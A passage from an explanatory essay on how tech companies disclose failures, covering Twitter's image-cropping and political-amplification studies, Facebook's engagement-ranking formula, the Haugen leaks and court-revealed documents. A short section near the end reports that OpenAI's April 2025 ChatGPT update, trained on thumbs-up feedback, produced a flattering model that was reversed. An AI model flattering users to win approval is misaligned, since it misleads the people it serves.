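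On 5 October, the day Facebook published its detailed account of the outage, its former employee Frances Haugen testified to American senators about internal research on other failures that the company had kept to itself. This contrast suggests that openness about a failure depends on the kind of failure as well as the kind of company. Like Anthropic's later bugs in the software that serves Claude, the outage had a definite start, a traceable cause and a fix. But the outage was also obvious to everyone, so this comparison cannot show which of these features led Facebook to explain it.

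### Which face the crop kept

Twitter's studies are a better test because they examined algorithms that treated people unequally. In September 2020, users posted examples of Twitter's automatic photo previews keeping a white face and cutting out a Black one. The software scored each part of a picture for "saliency", a prediction of where people would look first, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

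On 1 October 2020, Twitter said in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its tests before release had found no racial or gender bias, and called its failure to publish them "an oversight". For each pair of groups, staff had run 200 trials, each time combining two faces in one image and recording which one the cropping system favoured. Chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a modest bias.

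Three Twitter employees then ran a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, put photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which cut the margin of error to about one point. If the model treated two groups alike, each would win half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), published on 19 May, gives these differences from 50%:

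- 8 points in favour of women over men;
- 4 points in favour of white people over Black people;
- 7 points in favour of white women over Black women;
- 2 points in favour of white men over Black men.

Twitter's cropping software favoured the white person in about 54% of pairings with a Black person. Users had also complained that the software focused on women's bodies, but only about three crops in 100 missed the head, for men and women alike. Those crops usually centred on a detail such as the number on a sports shirt.

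Yee and colleagues suspected that the model favoured high contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their photographs. When they scored each photograph separately, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. This fits the contrast theory, but they called their evidence speculative. They also described "argmax bias", which arises because the software always picks the highest score. If two faces in a photograph score, say, 0.80 and 0.79, the software crops to the first face every time anyone posts it, although the scores barely differ.

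Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and it began showing standard photographs whole on phones. That summer it also paid outsiders to look for more bias in the cropping model, which suggests it wasn't only trying to end the coverage. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winning entry showed that the model was biased toward slim, young faces with light or warm skin.

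Twitter took about eight months from the first complaints to publish its full explanation, much longer than the chatbot developers took. But it published its code and methods, which let outsiders repeat the analysis.

### A five-year experiment on the feed

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed. The Conversation reports that the groups had 11,617,373 and 46,470,596 users.

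The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. The amplification of a group of tweets was

$$A = \frac{r_R/n_R}{r_C/n_C} - 1$$

Here $n_R$ is the number of people with the ranked feed, and $r_R$ is the number of them who saw any of the tweets. The terms $n_C$ and $r_C$ are the same figures for the chronological feed. If a party's tweets reach 30% of people with the ranked feed and 10% of those with the chronological feed, amplification is 2, or 200%.

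Ranking amplified every major party, but in six of the seven countries it amplified the main party on the right significantly more than the main party on the left. Germany showed no significant difference. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals; in Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

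Huszár and colleagues found no link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles every politician's reach, from 10 people to 20. If two politicians in one party reach separate audiences both with and without ranking, their combined reach also doubles, from 20 to 40. If two politicians in another party reach separate audiences without ranking but the same 20 people with it, their combined reach stays at 20.

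Ranking influenced both groups in the experiment, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts shared by people with the ranked one. The measured effects are therefore probably smaller than the real ones. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing.

### What Twitter could not explain

Twitter announced the results on 21 October 2021. In the post that came with the paper, Twitter said it knew what was happening but not why, and that it needed a "root cause analysis" before deciding what to change. Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’* reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, also said the company did not know the cause. The ranking might have rewarded right-wing politicians' posts because they drew more comments, or the ranking itself might have been at fault.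 Chowdhury's colleague Jutta Williams told Platformer that the company had not intended to favour any political side.

Outside researchers have since found part of the answer. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry tweets by 0.47 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed, and partisan ones by 0.24. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, which used feeds collected after Elon Musk bought the company, again found that right-leaning accounts gained reach, probably because they posted more agitating content and got attention from Musk. The amplification of agitating posts might also explain the results from 2020, which predate Musk's ownership.

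Twitter's disclosure is unusually good evidence of openness, because nobody outside could have compared the two groups. However, the results also gave the company an answer to critics on the right. Huszár and colleagues noted that politicians on all sides accused Twitter of silencing them or amplifying their opponents. Platformer also pointed out that neither of Twitter's studies was likely to set off a full congressional investigation. Twitter did not say when its staff first saw the pattern, though the data end 14 months before the announcement.

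### Facebook's experience of publishing

Much earlier, in June 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published a paper in the journal PNAS on an experiment with the feeds of 689,003 users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had left some positive posts out of certain users' feeds and some negative posts out of others'. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

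The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. PNAS added an editorial expression of concern, and Facebook introduced a stricter internal review of its research. Few people would have heard of the test if Facebook hadn't published it, so managers could easily have concluded that publishing was the mistake.

On 5 November 2018, Facebook released a report it had commissioned from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, on Facebook's role in Myanmar. Facebook accepted that it had done too little to stop people using its service to incite violence. United Nations investigators had already criticised the company publicly. No law required Facebook to publish the report, but its release is weak evidence that the company would have admitted this without outside pressure.

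In August 2021, Facebook published what appeared to be its first report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States, covering April to June. Two days later, the New York Times revealed that the company had prepared a report for January to March and shelved it because executives feared it would make the company look bad. The most viewed link in that earlier report was a news article about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination, which opponents of vaccines had shared. Facebook then published the earlier report, and a spokesman said the company had delayed it to fix its system.

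The choice of measure also affected what readers learned. Platformer summarised an analysis by The Markup, a news site, which found that Facebook ranked links by how many different people saw them rather than by how often they appeared. Suppose one link appears once to each of a million people, and another appears ten times to each of 200,000. The first would rank higher, although the second has twice as many views. The Markup found that counting views instead made right-wing publishers look much more successful.

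### How these differ from a post-mortem

Facebook's experiment on emotions and its lists of popular posts could both reveal something about the feed, but neither was an account of a failure. Twitter's two studies come closer to being such accounts, though they lack parts that the outage account has.

| | Start of the problem | Cause | Why nobody caught it earlier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's outage | 4 October 2021 | A maintenance command | A bug in the audit tool | More testing and drills |
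| Twitter's cropping | 2018, when the crop went live | Possibly contrast | Not explained, though the early tests were small | Whole photographs |
| Twitter's political amplification | 2016 at the earliest | Unknown | Not discussed | More research |

Twitter's studies provide stronger measurements than many post-mortems because they compare large groups and give margins of error. They give much less information about decisions, and omit who chose the weights in the ranking, what those people expected and whether anyone had warned them.

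### From studies to source code

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Musk fired the transparency teams and shut down the interface that researchers used to collect tweets in bulk, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. On 31 March 2023 the company published its ranking code in what it called "a new era of transparency", but withheld the trained models, user data and the code for ranking advertisements.

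Narayanan, at the Knight Institute, found that the release also lacked the code for training most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts. This was a serious omission because platforms often demote borderline posts without telling anyone. The code multiplied Twitter Blue subscribers' scores by two to four, but it didn't show how many more people saw their posts because of this. CSMaP called the release "transparency theater", which seems fair given that the company had just made independent research much harder.

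The published code then went about two years without an update, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box* reported in January 2026. X, formerly Twitter, released new code that month, and PPC Land quotes Musk's pledge to do so every four weeks. In July, Musk promised to open the whole codebase. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers had fallen short.

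X's August 2026 release was more substantial. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X said outside researchers had trained and run its scoring system themselves. Kumari describes a pilot tool that shows some users which labels may be limiting their reach. These disclosures are useful, but they do not replace a study like the one from 2021, which measured how ranking affected the spread of political posts.

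The change of ownership explains the end of Twitter's studies better than backlash does. Platformer had praised the research as a model for other companies, while warning that such teams are fragile, and Musk's layoffs began within days of the sale. Some voluntary publication has continued under Musk, and X has released far more code than Twitter did before him.

Backlash is a more plausible explanation than ownership for what happened at Facebook, since Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout. Backlash did not stop all research, though. In 2023, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company since October 2021, published several experiments on its feeds during the 2020 American election. Meta was less willing to let outsiders choose what to examine. Journalists had used CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook owned, to show that right-wing commentators often drew the most engagement,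 and Facebook published its reports on widely viewed posts partly in response. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and offered approved researchers a replacement that most journalists could not use. Fewer outsiders could then spot a problem first, so the company was under less pressure to report problems itself.

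## The Facebook Files and other leaks

In January 2018 Facebook made a major change to how its News Feed ranked posts. Staff soon warned that the new ranking was spreading angry and misleading posts. The public did not learn of their warnings until September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal began publishing the "Facebook Files", a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left the company.

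### Points for interaction

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to improve people's well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. The feed would favour posts that got people talking, and he expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal's article on the change, Hagey and Horwitz described a motive that Facebook publicised much less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years users had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The two motives were compatible. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and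 added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Facebook measured the results with a points total called meaningful social interactions (MSI). The main values were:

- 1 point for a like;
- 5 points for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text;
- 30 points for a significant comment, message or reshare.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

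In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people see each of two posts, a holiday photo and an attack on a politician.

| | Points each | Holiday photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| All interactions | | 106 | 62 |
| Total points | | 180 | 530 |

The attack gets nearly three times as many points from far fewer interactions, because an insult in the comments counts as much as a congratulation. Even if all 30 of the attack's reactions were angry and angry reactions were worth nothing, it would still score higher, 380 to 180. The multipliers could reverse the order. If interactions between friends counted triple, and only the photo's were between friends, the photo would score higher, 540 to 530. Hagey and Horwitz did not report the multipliers' real values.

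The change largely worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the feed was rewarding divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaints seriously and cited them in a memo about the "unhealthy side effects"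 of the ranking change on politics and news.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties felt the change was also pushing them towards more extreme policies, according to *Whistleblower*, CBS News' transcript of its interview with Haugen.

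Politicians have an obvious reason to blame software for their own nastiness, and the researchers were reporting interviews rather than an experiment. But the parties are somewhat more believable because they were complaining about a tactic that worked for them.

Later, staff concentrated on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if Facebook expected people to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a post is likely to earn 1 point from you directly. There is a 5% chance that you will reshare it, and a reshare would lead to 60 points from people further along the chain. Downstream MSI adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 points, so three quarters of the score comes from people you may never have met. As a result, the formula could fill your feed with posts that strangers would argue about, even though it was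 meant to bring friends together.

Early tests showed that reducing this boost for posts about politics and health also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. In a memo that April, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but she added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is Stepanov's account of a meeting rather than Zuckerberg's own words, but it shows that her team believed a fix for harmful posts must not reduce engagement much.

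In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice president in charge of ranking, said the disadvantages of using engagement to rank posts on sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits.

The Journal published its article on 15 September 2021, about three years and eight months after the change. The disclosure lag was a little over three years if counted from the surveys of summer 2018, and even then the account came from journalists. Outsiders had noticed part of the effect earlier. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the new feed had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But outsiders didn't have the formula or the evidence that Facebook's staff had seen the same thing.

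Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. His reply is fair, but it answers a stronger claim than the memos made. The formula could have made posts on Facebook angrier without making the country much more divided. In one of the academic experiments that Meta supported during the 2020 election, people whose feeds had no reshared posts for three months saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

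### The weight of an angry face

A month after the Journal's article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported in the Washington Post how Facebook had weighted its emoji reactions. In 2017 the company made each reaction worth five likes to encourage people to use them, but that year it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

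An employee asked at the time whether the high weight would favour controversial posts, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Proposals to lower the weight failed twice that year, partly because managers did not want to treat some emotions differently from others. The weights changed as follows, with a like always worth 1.

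| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active on the site as before. There was no apparent trade-off between safety and engagement for this one change. Facebook could have learned this far earlier by testing it.

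Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger although all five new reactions had the same weight. The Post's own figures support this. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so Facebook rewarded "love" about 26 times as often. But the angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts, and Facebook kept rewarding them for more than a year after its staff confirmed this.

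The documents also exposed a simpler engineering fault. Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still be at the top of the feed after the score was halved. A chatbot developer might well have published a post-mortem about a bug like that, but the public learned of this one from the leak.

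### What Instagram asked teenagers

The most damaging article in the series was about teenagers on Instagram, which Facebook owned. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide on which researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

That figure came from a survey Facebook's staff presented in November 2019. The survey covered 22,410 people in six countries, according to Digital Wellbeing, a site that republished the slides. Respondents first answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about hard experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Those who said yes to at least one were then asked more about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

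Although the full sample was large, Facebook said in its notes on the slides that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the questions about body image. With 150 answers, chance alone could move a result of 32% by about seven points either way. The girls were also not a representative sample of Instagram's users.

In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. Among them, 22% said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. For example, 57% of those who had felt sad said it made things better, and 9% said it made things worse.

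Raychoudhury was right about the slide's headline, although Wells and colleagues had mentioned that the slide summarised research on girls with these problems. Facebook also had a good answer to the Journal's most alarming statistic, that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. It came from a different survey, of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers. The chart with these percentages left out everyone who had none of the listed problems or said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. Facebook said that 16 of the 2,605 teenagers surveyed, or 0.6%, had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram, and it rounded this figure to 1%.

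The same researchers ran focus groups and interviews with 40 teenagers chosen because they were struggling. According to a slide, the teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression "unprompted". But in its notes, Facebook quotes a discussion guide that included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

These limits are serious, but they also apply to Raychoudhury's argument that Instagram helps many teenagers, which relied on the same teenagers' opinions of it. Facebook also had more evidence than the two 2019 surveys. In 2021 its researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of how long they had used Instagram and what they had seen there. That design is considerably stronger, though it still can't establish cause by itself.

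Facebook published only the two slide decks from 2019, with notes that called some of its researchers' wording "myopic". Later that day, the Journal published six documents, including some that Facebook left out, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* (2021).

The slides are better evidence of what managers had been told than of how Instagram affects teenagers. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. In March 2021 he told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the company's own studies, and Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include them. Facebook explained that its research was "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally."

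The Journal also described Project Daisy, a test in which Instagram hid the number of likes on posts. Staff told Zuckerberg that it had not improved teenagers' well-being. Executives still argued for releasing it because the press and parents would see it as a "strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users", and Facebook gave users the option to hide likes in May 2021. This is unusually direct evidence that reputation was a motive. But Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that hiding likes had not much changed how people felt.

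### How the documents got out

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work against misinformation after losing a friend to online conspiracy theories. She told CBS News that she lost faith in the company after the 2020 election, when it dissolved her team, Civic Integrity. Facebook said it had moved the team's work to other units. In 2021 she secretly photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal research on her screen. She wanted enough material that nobody could question whether it was real.

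Haugen left in May and gave documents to the Journal. Her lawyer, John Tye of the non-profit group Whistleblower Aid, explained the legal strategy in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). He advised her to file complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law in American financial markets. She hesitated because she did not want to be the company's adversary, but the complaints would protect her against retaliation. American law also prevents companies from stopping employees from giving documents to the SEC. A whistleblower whose information leads to a successful SEC action can receive 10–30% of the money recovered.

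By October, Whistleblower Aid had spent more than $250,000 on lawyers, travel, equipment and a team to black out names before the documents went to Congress. Few employees could do this alone, which is one reason to be careful about treating an absence of leaks as a sign that a company has nothing to hide.

Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified in the Senate two days later. At the end of the month, dozens of news organisations published their own articles based on the documents under the name "Facebook Papers". KSL's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech* reported that several state attorneys general, including those of California, Vermont and Tennessee, had also received some of the documents.

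### From users' harm to investors' money

Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Because the SEC protects investors, they had to argue in each one that Facebook had misled current or prospective shareholders. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* lists the subjects, which include human trafficking, hate speech, special treatment of celebrities and the number of people advertisements reached. In the complaint about MSI, her lawyers contrasted Zuckerberg's promise of meaningful interactions with internal findings that links got more traffic when they provoked more negative comments.

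Facebook denied that it had misled anyone, and said that blaming it for polarisation ignored deeper causes. A commentator for Thomson Reuters doubted that Haugen's complaints amounted to securities fraud, even if Facebook had harmed society. The SEC would not say in 2021 whether it was investigating. Haugen filed two more complaints in February 2022, about false claims on climate change and Covid.

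In October 2021 the Ohio attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of a state pension fund that had invested in it. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety* reports that the lawsuit drew largely on the material Haugen leaked and that a federal judge refused to dismiss it. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would show that the company broke the law.

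In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states up to $17 billion over ten years to settle a case about children's safety. It denied the allegations, including that it had known about risks to children and hidden them. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta must also accept an independent auditor with wide access to its information. Hughes (2026) reports that Haugen called the settlement a great starting point for regulating social media. It is hard to say how much she helped the states' case, because they later obtained many more documents through their lawsuits.

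### Béjar and the researchers of 2025

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified to the Senate in November 2023. He had returned to work on Instagram as a consultant and helped run a survey that asked users about bad experiences in the previous week. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Béjar sent the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, and told the senators that the executives had done too little.

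Meta replied that such surveys had led it to add new safety features. It also said, correctly, that surveys and its published figures measured different things. Facebook usually published prevalence, the share of all views that were of rule-breaking posts. In October 2021 it put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05%. At that rate, someone who looks at 2,000 posts a week would still see one hate speech post a week on average. Survey results and prevalence can both be accurate, but prevalence, which Facebook chose to publish, sounds far more reassuring. It might not include unwanted advances in private messages at all.

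In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told senators that the company had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. They were part of a group of current and former employees who had given documents to Congress. They said Meta's lawyers began screening sensitive research after Haugen's leak, and sometimes blocked it or told researchers how to word it. Sattizahn said managers had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German boy described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother.

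Meta called the claims nonsense and accused the witnesses of choosing documents to fit a false story. It said privacy law required it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. Those approvals contradict the charge of a general ban, but they don't show what questions the lawyers removed from the studies, which was the witnesses' more specific complaint.

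### How far to trust a leak

The main advantage of a leaked memo is that employees wrote it for colleagues at the time of the events, usually without expecting anyone else to read it. Facebook's data scientists had no public relations reason to call their company's approach unhealthy.

Leaks can also reveal explanations that a company has but hasn't published. In January 2021 The Markup found, from a panel of users who shared their feeds, that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising Congress that it would stop. Facebook told Congress only that "technical issues" were to blame. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) describes leaked logs in which Facebook's staff had in effect written a decent post-mortem. They began investigating on the day the January article appeared, and found that old recommendations could stay on servers and phones for 24 to 48 hours.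 They also found that Facebook classified groups by their last seven days of posts, so a political group that went quiet for a week dropped off the blocked list.

The Markup's own measurements matter here as much as the logs because they confirmed that the fault affected real users and showed that it continued six months later. Leaks rarely settle how common a problem is. In this case, Facebook replied that the groups in question made up at most 0.2% of those recommended to the panel.

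Haugen's documents are also lopsided. She had worked on misinformation and then on counter-espionage, among people whose job was to find problems, and she copied what she thought would matter to the public. An employee in charge of helping small businesses would have collected a very different set. Journalists then chose which of her documents to report on. CBS News quoted one employee who defended the leadership, along with a colleague's scornful reply, but viewers could not tell how many others agreed with either.

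Leaked documents leave gaps even when they are selected honestly. Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents how Facebook had used a 2019 mechanism for demoting posts with too many angry reactions, or what effect it had. The documents cover employees' proposals much more fully than managers' reasons for refusing them, which may have been better or worse than they appear.

### The price of having studied a problem

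Some people argue that leaks lead companies to do less research. Facebook was embarrassed mainly because it had surveyed teenagers at all. Its researchers had written that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat, but no similar research from those companies was public, so a rival that had not surveyed its users looked better. This matches the model described earlier, in which a firm benefits from being known for rarely learning anything.

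Individual researchers face a similar incentive. After the leak, Facebook published notes calling its own staff's headlines sensational and their charts misleading. Anyone who read those notes would probably have written more vaguely the next time, or consulted a lawyer first. If Sattizahn and Savage are right, Meta then required researchers to consult a lawyer.

Losing internal research would matter, because it sometimes improved the product without any publicity. Facebook reduced downstream MSI ("meaningful social interactions", a ranking measure) for health and politics, and stopped counting angry reactions, a year or more before the Journal's series. Alex Stamos, a former head of security, was less hopeful. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) quotes him as saying that executives had built large research teams in the belief that knowing what was wrong would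 lead to change, but the teams had run into the power of the growth and policy departments.

The argument that leaks deter companies from doing internal research is stronger than the evidence for it. The evidence comes largely from former employees, whose accounts Meta disputes, and companies have many other reasons to cut research, including cost. Even if leaks do have this effect, it doesn't follow that employees should keep quiet. A company that studies less after a leak has chosen to do so, when it could instead publish its findings itself, as Twitter did in the same year.

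In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) asked Congress for full access to data for research that Facebook did not direct. If outsiders could run the surveys and compare the feeds, a company would gain much less by avoiding such research itself.

### MSI and ChatGPT's thumbs-up

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric closely resembles the reward that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training in April 2025. Facebook treated comments and reactions as signs of a meaningful post, and OpenAI treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. Each company then judged its change partly by counting the behaviour it had just rewarded, so the test results looked good, but employees at both companies sensed that something was wrong.

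OpenAI reversed and explained its change within eight days. Facebook weakened parts of its formula from 2018 onwards, mostly in 2020, but didn't announce until August 2021 that it was reducing the weight of engagement for political posts. In October 2021 its spokeswoman was still describing MSI as a way to improve people's experience.

The two cases differ most in what the signals mean. Someone who gives a thumbs-up approves of the answer, even if unwisely, but someone who writes a furious comment may hate the post. Facebook's measure could therefore rise while people enjoyed their feeds less. Facebook had the clearer warning, because its surveys suggested as early as 2018 that this was happening, while OpenAI's users had seemed to like the flattering model in tests.

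OpenAI also had a much easier problem to fix than Facebook, because it could withdraw one update, which users had already started mocking, and restore the previous model. By 2019 publishers and political parties had adapted to Facebook's ranking formula, and abandoning it might have brought back the fall in comments that had alarmed managers in 2017. Zuckerberg was also protecting the company's main measure of success.

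There is also less public evidence about OpenAI than about Facebook. Facebook's employees argued over MSI in memos that are now public because Haugen copied them. The only public record of doubts inside OpenAI before the launch is the company's own brief mention of its testers' unease. OpenAI was certainly faster, but only its internal messages could show whether its managers took warnings more seriously than Facebook's did.

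## What court cases revealed about social media feeds

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that no employee has leaked. Thousands of families, school districts and American states have sued Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap (the maker of Snapchat) over harm to young users. Colin Lecher reported in The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) that cases in a federal and a state court in California were revealing documents that embarrassed the companies. Most of these documents became public years after employees wrote them.

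### From a company's files to the public

In discovery, a company may hold back privileged documents, mainly confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. A judge usually also issues a protective order, which lets the opposing lawyers read confidential documents but not publish them, so most of what a company hands over never reaches the public.

Company documents start to become public when lawyers use them in court. When lawyers quote a confidential memo in a complaint or motion, they give the judge the full text and file a public version with the sensitive passages blacked out. American courts generally presume that the public may read what lawyers file, so a company has to justify keeping a passage secret, and journalists can ask the judge to unseal it. At trial, lawyers show exhibits to the jury in open court, and witnesses have to answer questions about them.

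Each step from a company's files to the news leaves less for the public to see. To use invented numbers, suppose a company hands over a million pages, lawyers quote from 500, jurors see 100, and newspapers print ten sentences. All ten could be genuine and still give a poor idea of the rest of the million pages.

### A redaction that failed

Kentucky was one of more than a dozen states that sued TikTok in October 2024. The state's lawyers had blacked out parts of their complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read those parts by copying and pasting the text. The station and NPR reported on about 30 pages of redacted material. A judge then sealed the whole complaint at the request of the state's attorney general.

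TikTok had calculated that people form a habit of using the app after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers noted that videos can be as short as eight seconds, so a user could watch 260 in under 35 minutes, and concluded that an average user was then likely to become addicted. The lawyers inferred addiction from a figure that TikTok had calculated for habit. At 30 seconds a video, watching 260 would take more than two hours.

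TikTok tested a time limit that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes, and their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. One of TikTok's measures of the tool's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Instagram's executives had argued for hiding likes on similar grounds.

TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. Readers could not check this because they had only the passages Kentucky's lawyers had chosen, which became public only because of a mistake with a computer file.

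### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happened when people deactivated Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The study became public in November 2025, when lawyers for American school districts quoted internal documents about it in an unredacted court filing.

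According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the lawyers alleged that Meta buried the result, calling off further work and internally dismissing the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that had withheld its cigarette research.

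Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed. Studies of this type do have a serious weakness, usually called an expectation effect. Participants who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better after leaving it, and then report that they do. In a drug trial, researchers can hide who is getting the treatment by giving half the patients a dummy pill, but they can't hide from participants that they have left Facebook.

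Suppose people who leave Facebook rate their mood half a point higher, on a ten-point scale, than people who stay. If 0.3 points of that come from expecting to feel better, leaving Facebook improved their mood by only 0.2. Researchers can't work out this split from the half-point difference alone. Meta's remark about the media narrative appears to refer to this problem, although the company could also use it as an excuse to ignore bad news.

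Meta could have foreseen the problem before the study began, so the objection is a less convincing reason for stopping. But companies run small early studies partly to find such flaws. Knowing whether Meta planned a better study and then dropped it would tell us more, and the published quotations do not settle that.

Academics working with Meta ran a much larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 American election. Reason magazine (2025) reported an average improvement in happiness, anxiety and depression of 0.038 standard deviations, about the same as 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, told the magazine he would want at least 0.21 to distinguish a real psychological effect from noise, and 0.41 before people might notice it in their lives.

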